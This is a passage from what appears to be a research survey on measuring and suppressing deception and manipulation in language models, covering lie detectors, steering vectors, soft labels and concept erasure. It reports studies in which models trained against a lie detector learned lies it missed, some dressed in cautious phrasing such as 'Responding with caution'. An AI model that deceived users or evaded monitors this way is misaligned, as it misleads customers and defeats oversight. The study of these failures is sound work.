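- In the trial-and-error method, training maximises *R* − β*D*, where *R* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, lying fell towards zero as β increased. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

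Cundy and Gleave tested small Llama models on a single dataset, with a fixed formula in place of human labellers, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. They also counted an answer as deceptive only if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicted it, so they could have counted a model as honest if it had moved from the lies in reply 8 to the misleading truth in reply 6.

They therefore measured a shift to deception that a detector misses, but not a shift from lies to misleading truths. Liang and colleagues' results don't show a shift from lies to misleading truths either, because outright false claims increased along with misleading ones. Yue and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 comes closer to showing one form of manipulation replacing another, because obfuscation rose as emotional blackmail fell, though their judge may have mistaken caution for obfuscation.

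### New wording, same conduct

A steering vector can work partly by making certain words less likely. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' tests, extreme steering towards lying made words such as "thieves" and "truth" more likely. Steering away from lying might only remove words associated with deception. An assistant could then introduce reply 5 with "to be completely open with you" and still leave out the battery.

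Cundy and Gleave saw something similar when they made the penalty for moving away from the starting model very small (β = 0.001). The model's answers all began with "Responding with caution", followed by "Initial reports suggest" and a short phrase about the topic. They sounded careful, but most were still lies. The detector relied partly on phrasing, so this wording helped the lies go undetected.

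Other interventions clearly change more than the wording. Huan and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B is told to lie, it prepares the lie while processing the formatting markers between the question and the answer. Disabling parts of the network at those markers often made the model tell the truth, but had much less effect when it was answering honestly.

They then searched the model's 1,024 attention heads, small units that pass information from one word to another. They switched off the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept it off while they looked for the next most effective one, and so on. With 12 heads off, the model gave wrong answers no more often than when it was trying to answer correctly. In one example, when asked for a made-up answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads off, it described the founder of Amazon.

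The edit changed the content of the answer rather than only removing suspicious words. But a user who asks for a made-up biography and gets the real one might reasonably call this over-suppression. The heads were identified in tests with short factual questions, where a lie is a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that switching them off would stop selective emphasis.

*Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a steering vector's effect depends on particular words. The researcher first lists words such as "lie", "trick" and "honest". For each of them, the model's last step has a vector *a*, and the direct effect of a steering vector *v* on the word's score is *a* · *v*. With one word on the list, the researcher replaces *v* with

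*v*′ = *v* − [(*a* · *v*) / (*a* · *a*)]*a*.

Now *a* · *v*′ = 0, so the new vector no longer raises or lowers that word directly. A similar formula covers a longer list. The researcher then runs the same honesty test with no steering, with *v* and with *v*′, and calculates

ρ = (score with *v*′ − score without steering) / (score with *v* − score without steering).

Huan and colleagues' honesty vector raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the prompt told the model to lie. If the stripped vector still raised the share to 50%, ρ would be 30/40 = 0.75, and most of the effect would not depend on a direct push to the listed words. If the share reached only 24%, ρ would be 4/40 = 0.1. The 50% and 24% figures are invented, and Gupta describes the mathematics and predictions but reports no results.

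Even a high ρ would leave some doubt, because the stripped vector could still act directly on words that aren't on the list, or change the model's reasoning in a way that makes it better at misleading people with true statements. Researchers need facts from outside the reply to check how the model behaves. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. A retailer could ask customers after the conversation how long they expect the battery to last.

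### Spill-over into other traits

Erasing one concept from an image generator often damages related concepts. Steering a language model has similar side effects, and can affect traits that seem to have little to do with the target.

The broadest measurements come from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl. They used five steering methods on three small models to change three kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, making things up, and social bias. They then tested the models on 18 datasets covering flattery, moral judgement, political views, reasoning and other traits. To summarise the side effects, they calculated

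√[(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ′ − *y*ᵢ)²],

where *y*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ′ are the scores on test *i* before and after steering, and *n* is the number of tests outside the target. If three scores change by 0, 3 and 4 percentage points, the result is about 2.9. The formula squares the changes, so improvements count as side effects just as much as losses do.

Reasoning hardly changed, with side effects below 2% on average. Social behaviours, which include flattery, favouring a brand and keeping users talking, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Removing a model's refusals often increased flattery and reduced its score on simple moral questions by up to 26%. Steering models against making up facts moved their political views by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others.

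For a retailer, this suggests that steering an assistant away from inventing prices could make it more flattering or more inclined to push one brand. But Siu and colleagues didn't steer against deception or manipulation, and they removed refusals instead of strengthening them. Their results show that side effects can be large and hard to predict, but they don't show which side effects honesty steering would have.

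Siu and colleagues applied the steering vector only when a prompt's activations were similar enough to a reference vector. This usually reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias looked so much like ordinary prompts that the method applied the vector too often. Even with this method, steering Llama-3.1-8B against contradicting its source text made it more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

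Developers can't rule out spill-over by checking that two directions are dissimilar. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of these effects. The paper's forecasting method, used before any steering, ranked side effects better than similarity did, so these effects aren't random.

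Side effects can also run in only one direction. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models as they wrote summaries. Making a summary more toxic also made it more negative, but the reverse effect wasn't noticeable. Strong steering also led models to invent facts that suited the target, so a model steered towards optimism might make up good news. Steering an assistant towards a warmer, less pushy tone could therefore add falsehoods.

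These problems grow with the strength of the intervention. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), any steering method that had a stronger effect than the baseline also caused more side effects overall. Written instructions have side effects too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal.

Honesty steering modestly reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the model scored 61.3% without steering and 59.4% to 59.7% with it. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may use some of the same parts of the network as creative and hypothetical thinking. However, steering towards lying lowered the score more, to 57.1%, so part of the loss may come from steering in any direction.

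### When a sharp line is worth its errors

A defender of clear-cut rules can accept all this and still argue that some harms are serious enough to justify the errors. If an omission about the battery of a portable oxygen machine could kill a passenger, losing some charming sales talk is acceptable. Clear-cut rules are also easier to check, and staff don't have to argue about every case.

The cost of each error shows when this reply works. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is manipulative, *M* the cost of letting a manipulative reply through and *F* the cost of suppressing an acceptable one. Suppressing the reply is the better choice if

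*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which means that the threshold for *p* should be

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If letting a manipulative reply through is as bad as suppressing a harmless one, the developer should suppress a reply when *p*, the probability that it is manipulative, is above 0.5. If letting it through is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.001, and the developer should suppress almost anything suspicious. These thresholds work only if the developer first adjusts *p* for how common manipulation is where the assistant is used.

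The same reasoning applies to the earlier detector that screens 10,000 replies. Its lower threshold catches 15 more clearly manipulative replies than the higher one, but also suppresses 81 more acceptable replies and 270 more borderline ones. Ignoring the borderline replies, the lower threshold is better if a miss is more than 81/15 = 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If suppressing a borderline reply is half as bad as suppressing an acceptable one, a miss must be more than (81 + 135)/15 = 14.4 times as bad. A vacuum cleaner shop might well choose the higher threshold, and a shop selling oxygen machines the lower one.

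The right threshold also depends on whose losses count. A retailer that counts its lost sales but ignores its customers' losses will set the threshold too high. Huan and colleagues gave a sales model 20 personalities, from one that would do anything to make a sale to one that valued long-term customers. The more honest sellers generally got lower sales scores. With honesty steering, sellers got higher sales scores at a given level of honesty than they did with personality prompts alone. But another model assigned the sales scores after reading the conversations, and no real customer bought anything.

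If the detector also helps to train the model, limiting false alarms to save money could teach the model to lie, because the model can learn from the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to prefer few false alarms, because checking them is expensive. Their detector caught about 68% of lies when they allowed false alarms on 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when they allowed them on 1%. With the trial-and-error method, the model learned to evade the detector at roughly the lower catch rate and to be honest at roughly the higher one.

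The formula treats *p* as uncertainty that more evidence could remove, which doesn't fit a borderline case such as reply 4. In such a case, the developer can ask what harm the reply does, whether or not it counts as manipulation. For example, half a sentence about the battery may be enough if the product is a vacuum cleaner, but not if it is an oxygen machine.

Suppression can also cause grave harm. If a health assistant can't frighten smokers with accurate facts, some who would have quit may keep smoking. When suppressing and allowing the behaviour can both do serious harm, *F* and *M* may be similar, and the threshold then belongs near the middle.

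A precise rule also works better if it doesn't follow the boundary of a vague concept. A ban on false statements allows the misleading truth in reply 6. The oxygen shop could instead require every recommendation to state the battery life in hours and compare it with the length of the customer's flight. This rule would exclude both reply 6 and the omission in reply 5, and anyone with the product sheet could check it. Its main drawback is that some replies would become a little tedious.

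## Methods that work with degrees instead of a yes-or-no label

A shop can write a precise rule about battery life, but not about every way of misleading a customer. Where a precise rule isn't possible, developers can keep some of the information about degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. They can do this when they label examples, act on a detector's score, and decide what a steering vector or an eraser should change.

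### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, where a majority vote keeps only the winner. To train a classifier on soft labels, a developer minimises the cross-entropy

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*꜀ log *q*꜀,

where *p*꜀ is the share of annotators who chose answer *c* and *q*꜀ is the probability that the classifier gives it. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators call reply 4 manipulative and 45 don't. If *q* is the classifier's probability for "manipulative", the loss is

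−0.55 ln *q* − 0.45 ln(1 − *q*).

This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.55, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 2.08 at *q* = 0.99. With the majority vote as the label, the loss is −ln *q*, which falls from 0.60 at *q* = 0.55 to 0.01 at *q* = 0.99, so training with this label pushes the classifier towards certainty about a case that split the annotators almost evenly.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three tasks by training small classifiers on the fixed outputs of larger models, much as one trains a probe. The last column gives the KL divergence, which is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value. Lower values mean a closer match to the annotators' votes.

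| Task | Votes per example | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| How polite a text is | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| What an ambiguous photo shows | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Classifiers trained on soft labels matched the votes better on every task, with no significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report that divergence from the votes fell by 32% on average, but the reductions calculated from their figures are 13%, 16% and 32% for the three tasks, or about 20% on average. The classifiers also became more uncertain where people disagreed, but the link was weak. On the sentence task, the correlation between classifier uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

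Most manipulation datasets have far fewer votes. With three annotators, reply 4 can get a label of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 0.55. One possible remedy is to train on the individual votes one at a time, which *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested on photos. This worked better than training on the average vote when each photo had only a few votes, and equally well with the full set of votes.

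A vote share measures disagreement among annotators, which only approximates the degree to which a concept applies. If 45 of 100 annotators don't know that the battery claim in reply 8 is false, its label may be 0.55 even though it is a clear lie. Annotators may also split because they understand "manipulative" in two different senses, even if each is sure of their answer. The classifier's score still mixes this disagreement with the classifier's own uncertainty. Soft labels reduce false certainty about contested cases, but the developer still has to pick a threshold, and unusual lies that are missing from the training data remain hard to catch.

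### Ordinal models

An ordinal model sorts cases into ordered levels, such as acceptable, borderline and manipulative. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends such models for ratings by computer users. These models treat each rating as a position on a hidden scale that ordered cut-points divide into levels. *K* levels need *K* − 1 cut-points, and the levels don't have to be equally wide.

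*Application of machine learning to monster level prediction* (2026), which uses the method to rate monsters for a tabletop game, gives the mathematics. Let *s* be a case's score, θₖ the cut-point above level *k*, and *f* Hampton's S-shaped function. Then

P(level *k* or below) = *f*(θₖ − *s*).

Suppose the cut-points are −1 and 2 and a reply scores 0. The chance that it is acceptable is *f*(−1) ≈ 0.27, and the chance that it is acceptable or borderline is *f*(2) ≈ 0.88. So the chance that it is borderline is about 0.61, and the chance that it is manipulative is about 0.12. The assistant could send acceptable replies, rewrite borderline ones and block manipulative ones. With only two levels, the model is the same logistic regression that most probes use.

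Different manipulation tactics can have different cut-points. *SIGMA* (2026) estimates the severity of depression from clinical interviews. For each symptom, it learns three cut-points on a common severity scale and how strongly the symptom varies with severity. A model of manipulation could similarly set a lower first cut-point for threats than for flattery.

Models' activations often contain the ordering that such a probe needs. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026), linear probes predicted ordered labels from the activations of models that process images and text. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the true labels was between 0.756 and 0.938. But on one dataset, it was at most 0.365 until the prompt included an explanation of the scale. A probe for degrees of manipulation might therefore work only if the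 model has been asked to judge them.

Adding cut-points to an existing yes-or-no detector is less promising. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) divided OpenAI's moderation scores for self-harm into four levels of suicide risk, with cut-points at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The scores for suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour overlapped so much that no fixed threshold separated them cleanly.

An ordinal model avoids treating a borderline reply like a blatant lie, but it assumes that every case fits on one scale. If a developer adds a fourth level for severe manipulation, the lower cut-points separate replies by whether they are manipulative, while the top one separates them by how severe the manipulation is. Ordinal models also handle missing facts badly. Suppose an assistant says that the price doubles at midnight, which is either a lie or useful information. A model that can't check the price list should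 divide its probability between the two outer levels, but with three levels and cut-points at −1 and 2, no score does this. A score of 0.5, halfway between the cut-points, gives 18% for each outer level and 64% for borderline, so a reply that can't be checked is scored as a vague one.

### Abstention

A detector can also abstain in doubtful cases and pass them to a person or to a slower check. This requires two thresholds, with a band between them. As before, let *p* be the probability that a reply is manipulative, *M* the cost of letting a manipulative reply through and *F* the cost of suppressing an acceptable one. Let *R* be the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers always get the answer right. Allowing the reply costs *pM* on average and suppressing it costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so a review is the cheapest option if

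*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*.

If both mistakes cost €10 and a review costs €2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If a review costs €5, the band disappears.

Suppose the retailer uses the detector that screened 10,000 replies at two thresholds, suppressing every reply above the higher threshold and sending those between the two for review. Reviewers get 366 replies, of which 81 are clearly acceptable, 15 clearly manipulative and 270 borderline. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 12 hours. Reviewers can release the 81 and stop the 15, but the 270 borderline replies have no right answer. For those, they could follow a house rule or have the assistant rewrite the reply as a balanced recommendation like reply 2, which may be quicker than debating whether the original was manipulative.

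The band also misses most of the 900 borderline replies. Of these, 540 score below it and go out to customers, and 90 score above it and never reach a reviewer. Five clearly manipulative replies also score below the band. Abstention therefore helps when a detector gives middling scores to the replies it is likely to misjudge, but not when it gives them very high or very low scores, as it might with the courteous forged invoice.

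The band's edges are also vague, because it is as unclear where borderline cases begin as where manipulation begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It does less harm here than at a single threshold, because a small change in score can send a reply to a reviewer but can't move it straight from allowed to blocked.

### Narrower targets

Developers can replace "manipulation" with a list of narrower features and check for each one separately. For the retailer, the list might begin like this:

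| Feature | How to check it | Replies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency or scarcity | Compare the deadline or stock level with the shop's records | 8 |
| Invented credentials | Look up the expert or certificate | None |
| No figure for the battery life | Search the reply for one | 5 and 6 |
| Appeal to guilt | Ask people or a judge model | 7 and 8 |

The first three have few borderline cases, but guilt is still a matter of degree. Two of the three can be checked using only the shop's records or the text of the reply. Narrow targets can also make detection more accurate, as happened with the probes matched to particular types of deception. They also reduce over-suppression, since a vivid but honest appeal like reply 3 has none of these features.

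Combining the results is difficult. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had language models mark which of nine standard symptoms of depression appeared in online posts, then estimated severity from the number of symptoms. One rule took its top threshold from the diagnostic manual, which requires at least five symptoms for a major depressive episode. Making the thresholds stricter didn't help, and the stricter rule caught none of the posts labelled severe in either of two collections. Such cut-offs suit a clinical interview, which covers every symptom, but a post mentions only a few. The alternative was to fit the thresholds to labelled posts, which again requires someone to judge each post's overall severity.

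Counting manipulative features could fail in the same way. A single lie about the battery of an oxygen machine counts as one feature, while mild flattery, a hint of guilt and some social pressure count as three. Checking for each feature separately would also miss manipulation that comes from a combination of tactics. An assistant might mention a real deadline, praise the customer's taste, describe the dust in her carpets and leave the battery until last. Each of these may be acceptable alone, but someone who reads all four in one conversation may reasonably call it manipulation. The checks would also miss any tactic that isn't on the list, and a model that still has a reason to mislead may switch to such tactics.

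### Steering that depends on the context

In ordinary steering, the coefficient is the same for every input. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, let the activations determine it:

*h*′ = *h* + (*w* · *h* + *b*)*v*.

The direction *v* has length 1 and stays fixed. The weights *w* and the constant *b* form a gate that sets how far the activations move. Two familiar methods are special cases. If *w* is zero, every input gets the same push. If *w* = −*v* and *b* = 0, the formula removes the direction entirely.

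A setting in between solves part of the problem with thresholds. The four replies in the earlier example had dishonesty scores of 1, 3.9, 4.1 and 8, where honest replies average 1. If *w* = −0.9*v* and *b* = 0.9, a score *s* becomes 0.1*s* + 0.9, and the four scores become 1, 1.29, 1.31 and 1.7. The honest reply doesn't change, the blatant lie moves close to it, and the two borderline replies stay together and in the right order. But an unusually honest reply with a score of 0 rises to 0.9. The borderline replies also lose most of what made them different from plain advice, including anything no one objected to.

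Gurgurov and colleagues train the gate instead of setting it by hand, using texts that show the desired attribute and a separate gate for each layer. They tested nine models on nine languages and on attributes such as formality, humour and truthfulness, but not manipulation. The gates scored between 1.3 and 21.9 points higher than a constant push, depending on the model, and beat written instructions on seven of the nine models. They also did less damage to performance on general knowledge tests, where two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with a gate and 62.3% with a constant push. But the gates are trained to make the desired attribute appear, and nobody checked whether texts that differed in degree before steering still differed afterwards.

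A gate changes the strength of steering but not its direction, so it can't help much with a heterogeneous concept. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a method that changes the direction as well. The method trains a function to score how strongly the activations express a concept, then steers along the function's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest from the current activations.

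This could fix the earlier example in which subtracting one vector made threats more threatening. There, flattery was at (1, 2) and threats at (1, −2), with manipulation as the first number and warmth as the second. Suppose the learned score is

*m* + *t*²/4,

where *m* is manipulation and *t* is warmth. Its gradient is (1, *t*/2), which is (1, 1) for flattery and (1, −1) for a threat. Moving against the gradient makes flattery less warm and threats less cold, and makes both less manipulative. Li and colleagues report stronger and more reliable control than with a fixed vector. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, go further and move the activations in several small steps along a path that can curve and differ from token to token. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, theirs was the first learned method to beat written instructions consistently.

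Conditional steering also controls whether the model is steered at all. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the steering vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can be a strict on-off switch or vary smoothly for borderline requests. It builds the vector by clustering the differences between good and bad answers and blending the cluster centres to suit the request. In one test, the method steered a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to refuse attempts to get around its safety rules. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97% to 34% without the gate, but only to 95% with it. The model resisted one type of attack 97% of the time in both cases.

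The gate clearly reduces over-suppression, but the main results don't compare the smooth version with the on-off switch, so they don't show that using degrees helped. The gate's value also represents confidence that a request needs steering, not how manipulative an answer is. Because the gate reads only the user's request, it would miss manipulation that appears only in the reply, as would the filters that screen requests.

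### Erasure with lists of what must go and what must stay

Most erasure methods specify only the target concept. The model's own geometry then determines which related concepts are also affected, and it can be a poor guide to which ones should be. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) found in *CRCE* that in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.419) and "pig" (0.466) than to "guide dog" (0.539). Removing everything within a certain distance of "dog" could therefore erase cats and leave guide dogs.

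CRCE has a language model write two lists for each target, one of related terms that must go and one of neighbours that must stay. The language model also rates its certainty about each term, and these ratings become weights from 1.0 down to 0.2. In the notation of the earlier erasure objective, the loss is the sum of three parts:

- ‖ε′(*c*) − *a*‖² for the target *c*, where *a* is a noise estimate that leads away from the target
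- the average of *w*‖ε′(*g*) − *a*‖² over terms *g* that must go, each with its weight *w*
- the average of *w*‖ε′(*k*) − ε(*k*)‖² over terms *k* that must stay, each with its weight *w*

The table shows the results for everyday objects. A vision model judged whether each image showed the concept. CRCE was not trained on the related terms and neighbours used here.

| Method | Target still appears | Related terms still appear | Neighbours still appear |
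|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.33% | 91.60% | 80.63% |
| ESD | 3.33% | 39.92% | 69.89% |
| Receler | 2.40% | 7.09% | 8.71% |
| CRCE | 1.25% | 26.31% | 79.56% |

CRCE preserved nearly all the neighbouring concepts, but the model still drew about a quarter of the related terms. Receler removed more of those terms, but it also removed almost all the neighbouring concepts.

The weights aren't membership degrees, although they look like them. The list for "horse" gives "war horse" low certainty and "wild horse" very low certainty, yet both are fully horses. They are just atypical horses, as a penguin is an atypical bird. A method that erases atypical members less thoroughly risks under-suppression.

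It is also unclear how much the grading helps. When Xue and colleagues set all the weights to 1, 36.00% of the unseen related terms still appeared, compared with 26.31% for the full method. Grading only the terms to keep left 27.53%, while grading only the terms to erase left 34.36%, yet they conclude that grading the terms to erase matters most. Since the weights are at most 1, grading the terms to keep mainly makes preservation count for less, and a single lower weight for all of them might have had a similar effect.

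*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) introduces FADE, a method that uses pictures to find a target concept's neighbours. The generator draws each concept, and FADE picks those whose images most resemble the target's. It then pushes the target towards an empty concept, keeps it apart from its neighbours and penalises changes to the neighbours. In a test with nine breeds of dog and species of flower and bird, FADE removed at least 99.6% of each target, and classifiers still recognised 90 to 97% of the images of its five closest neighbours. ESD removed every target, but classifiers recognised only 4 to 48% of the neighbours' images.

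On a score that combines erasure and preservation, FADE got between 94.6 and 98.6 when classifiers did the judging, but only 59.49 when 40 participants did. The participants judged only the three closest neighbours, which may be harder to preserve. FADE still had the highest score from participants, and the next method scored 49.38.

Other methods treat neighbours by degrees without using certainty ratings. Han, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, connect similar words in a network and let the target's influence fade with distance. However, they then erase the eight most affected concepts together, which brings back a sharp boundary. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* restores part of what its edit removes from neighbouring concepts. After it erased ten dog breeds at once, classifiers recognised 91.90% of the images of other breeds, but also 26.80%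 of the images of the erased breeds. It finds neighbours among Wikipedia titles and discards abstract terms, so it would probably discard "persuasion" and "tact", which a developer erasing manipulation would most want to protect.

For a language model, the list of things to erase could include misleading truths and false deadlines, and the list to keep could include vivid honest appeals, discretion and fiction about con men. This would protect the related concepts that someone thought to list. It wouldn't settle what to do with reply 4, which belongs on neither list, and erasure could still damage concepts that overlap with the target. For example, when CRCE erased the Joker, one related term was "Gotham City antagonist", and the generator could no longer draw Batman.

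### A test for whether a method respects degrees

Methods that do well on clear cases can treat borderline ones very differently. Suppose a researcher measures how often each of three interventions rewrites replies that 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of people call manipulative. The figures are invented.

| Intervention | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 98% |
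| Lenient | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 98% |
| Strict | 1% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

On clear cases alone, the three are identical. A shop selling oxygen machines might even prefer the strict one, but it should know that it is getting it. A test that would reveal the difference has four steps:

1. Write a few hundred replies that cover the whole ladder, including many that people are likely to disagree about. Vary the tactic while keeping the product and style similar, so that a method can't succeed by recognising the subject.
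2. Give at least 50 people the product sheet and have them rate each reply. Ask separately whether it is manipulative, how strongly, and whether any facts are missing. This keeps membership, intensity and ignorance apart.
3. Apply the method and plot its effect against the ratings. For a detector, the effect is its score. For steering or erasure, new raters should judge the replies before and after the change, without knowing which is which.
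4. Report clearly acceptable, borderline and clearly manipulative replies separately, and divide the last group into typical and untypical ones.

A plot is more informative than a correlation. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a language model set a numerical allocation in response to ten words for the size of a change. The allocations had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the expected order, but the model used only five different values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 0.50, and "moderately" produced less than that. The researchers chose the expected order themselves, so some of these differences may not matter to ordinary speakers.

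Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, criticise earlier steering research for comparing only positive and negative cases. Some evaluations cover more of the scale. Among those for erasure, Thakral and colleagues come closest to covering all of it, because they plot how well neighbouring concepts are preserved against their similarity to the target. ESD and Forget-Me-Not began to fail at a similarity of 78%, Receler at 80% and SPM at about 90%, while FADE preserved neighbours across the whole range. But a model measured the similarity, and the neighbours were separate breeds and species, so the plot shows damage to close neighbours and contains no borderline cases.

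For detectors, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) has the most suitable design. It fits ordinal probes to a model's activations and compares their output with experts' ratings of 320 summaries from 1 to 5. The ratings cover the whole scale, but they concern summary quality rather than deception or manipulation, and the median does not show how far the experts disagreed. For steering, Cho's experiment with weak and strong words is the nearest equivalent, because it checked whether differences between word pairs remained after steering. Shen and colleagues collected human ratings of manipulation from 1 to 5, but from two annotators and for only 17 conversations, and a single point on the plot would need nearly all of them.
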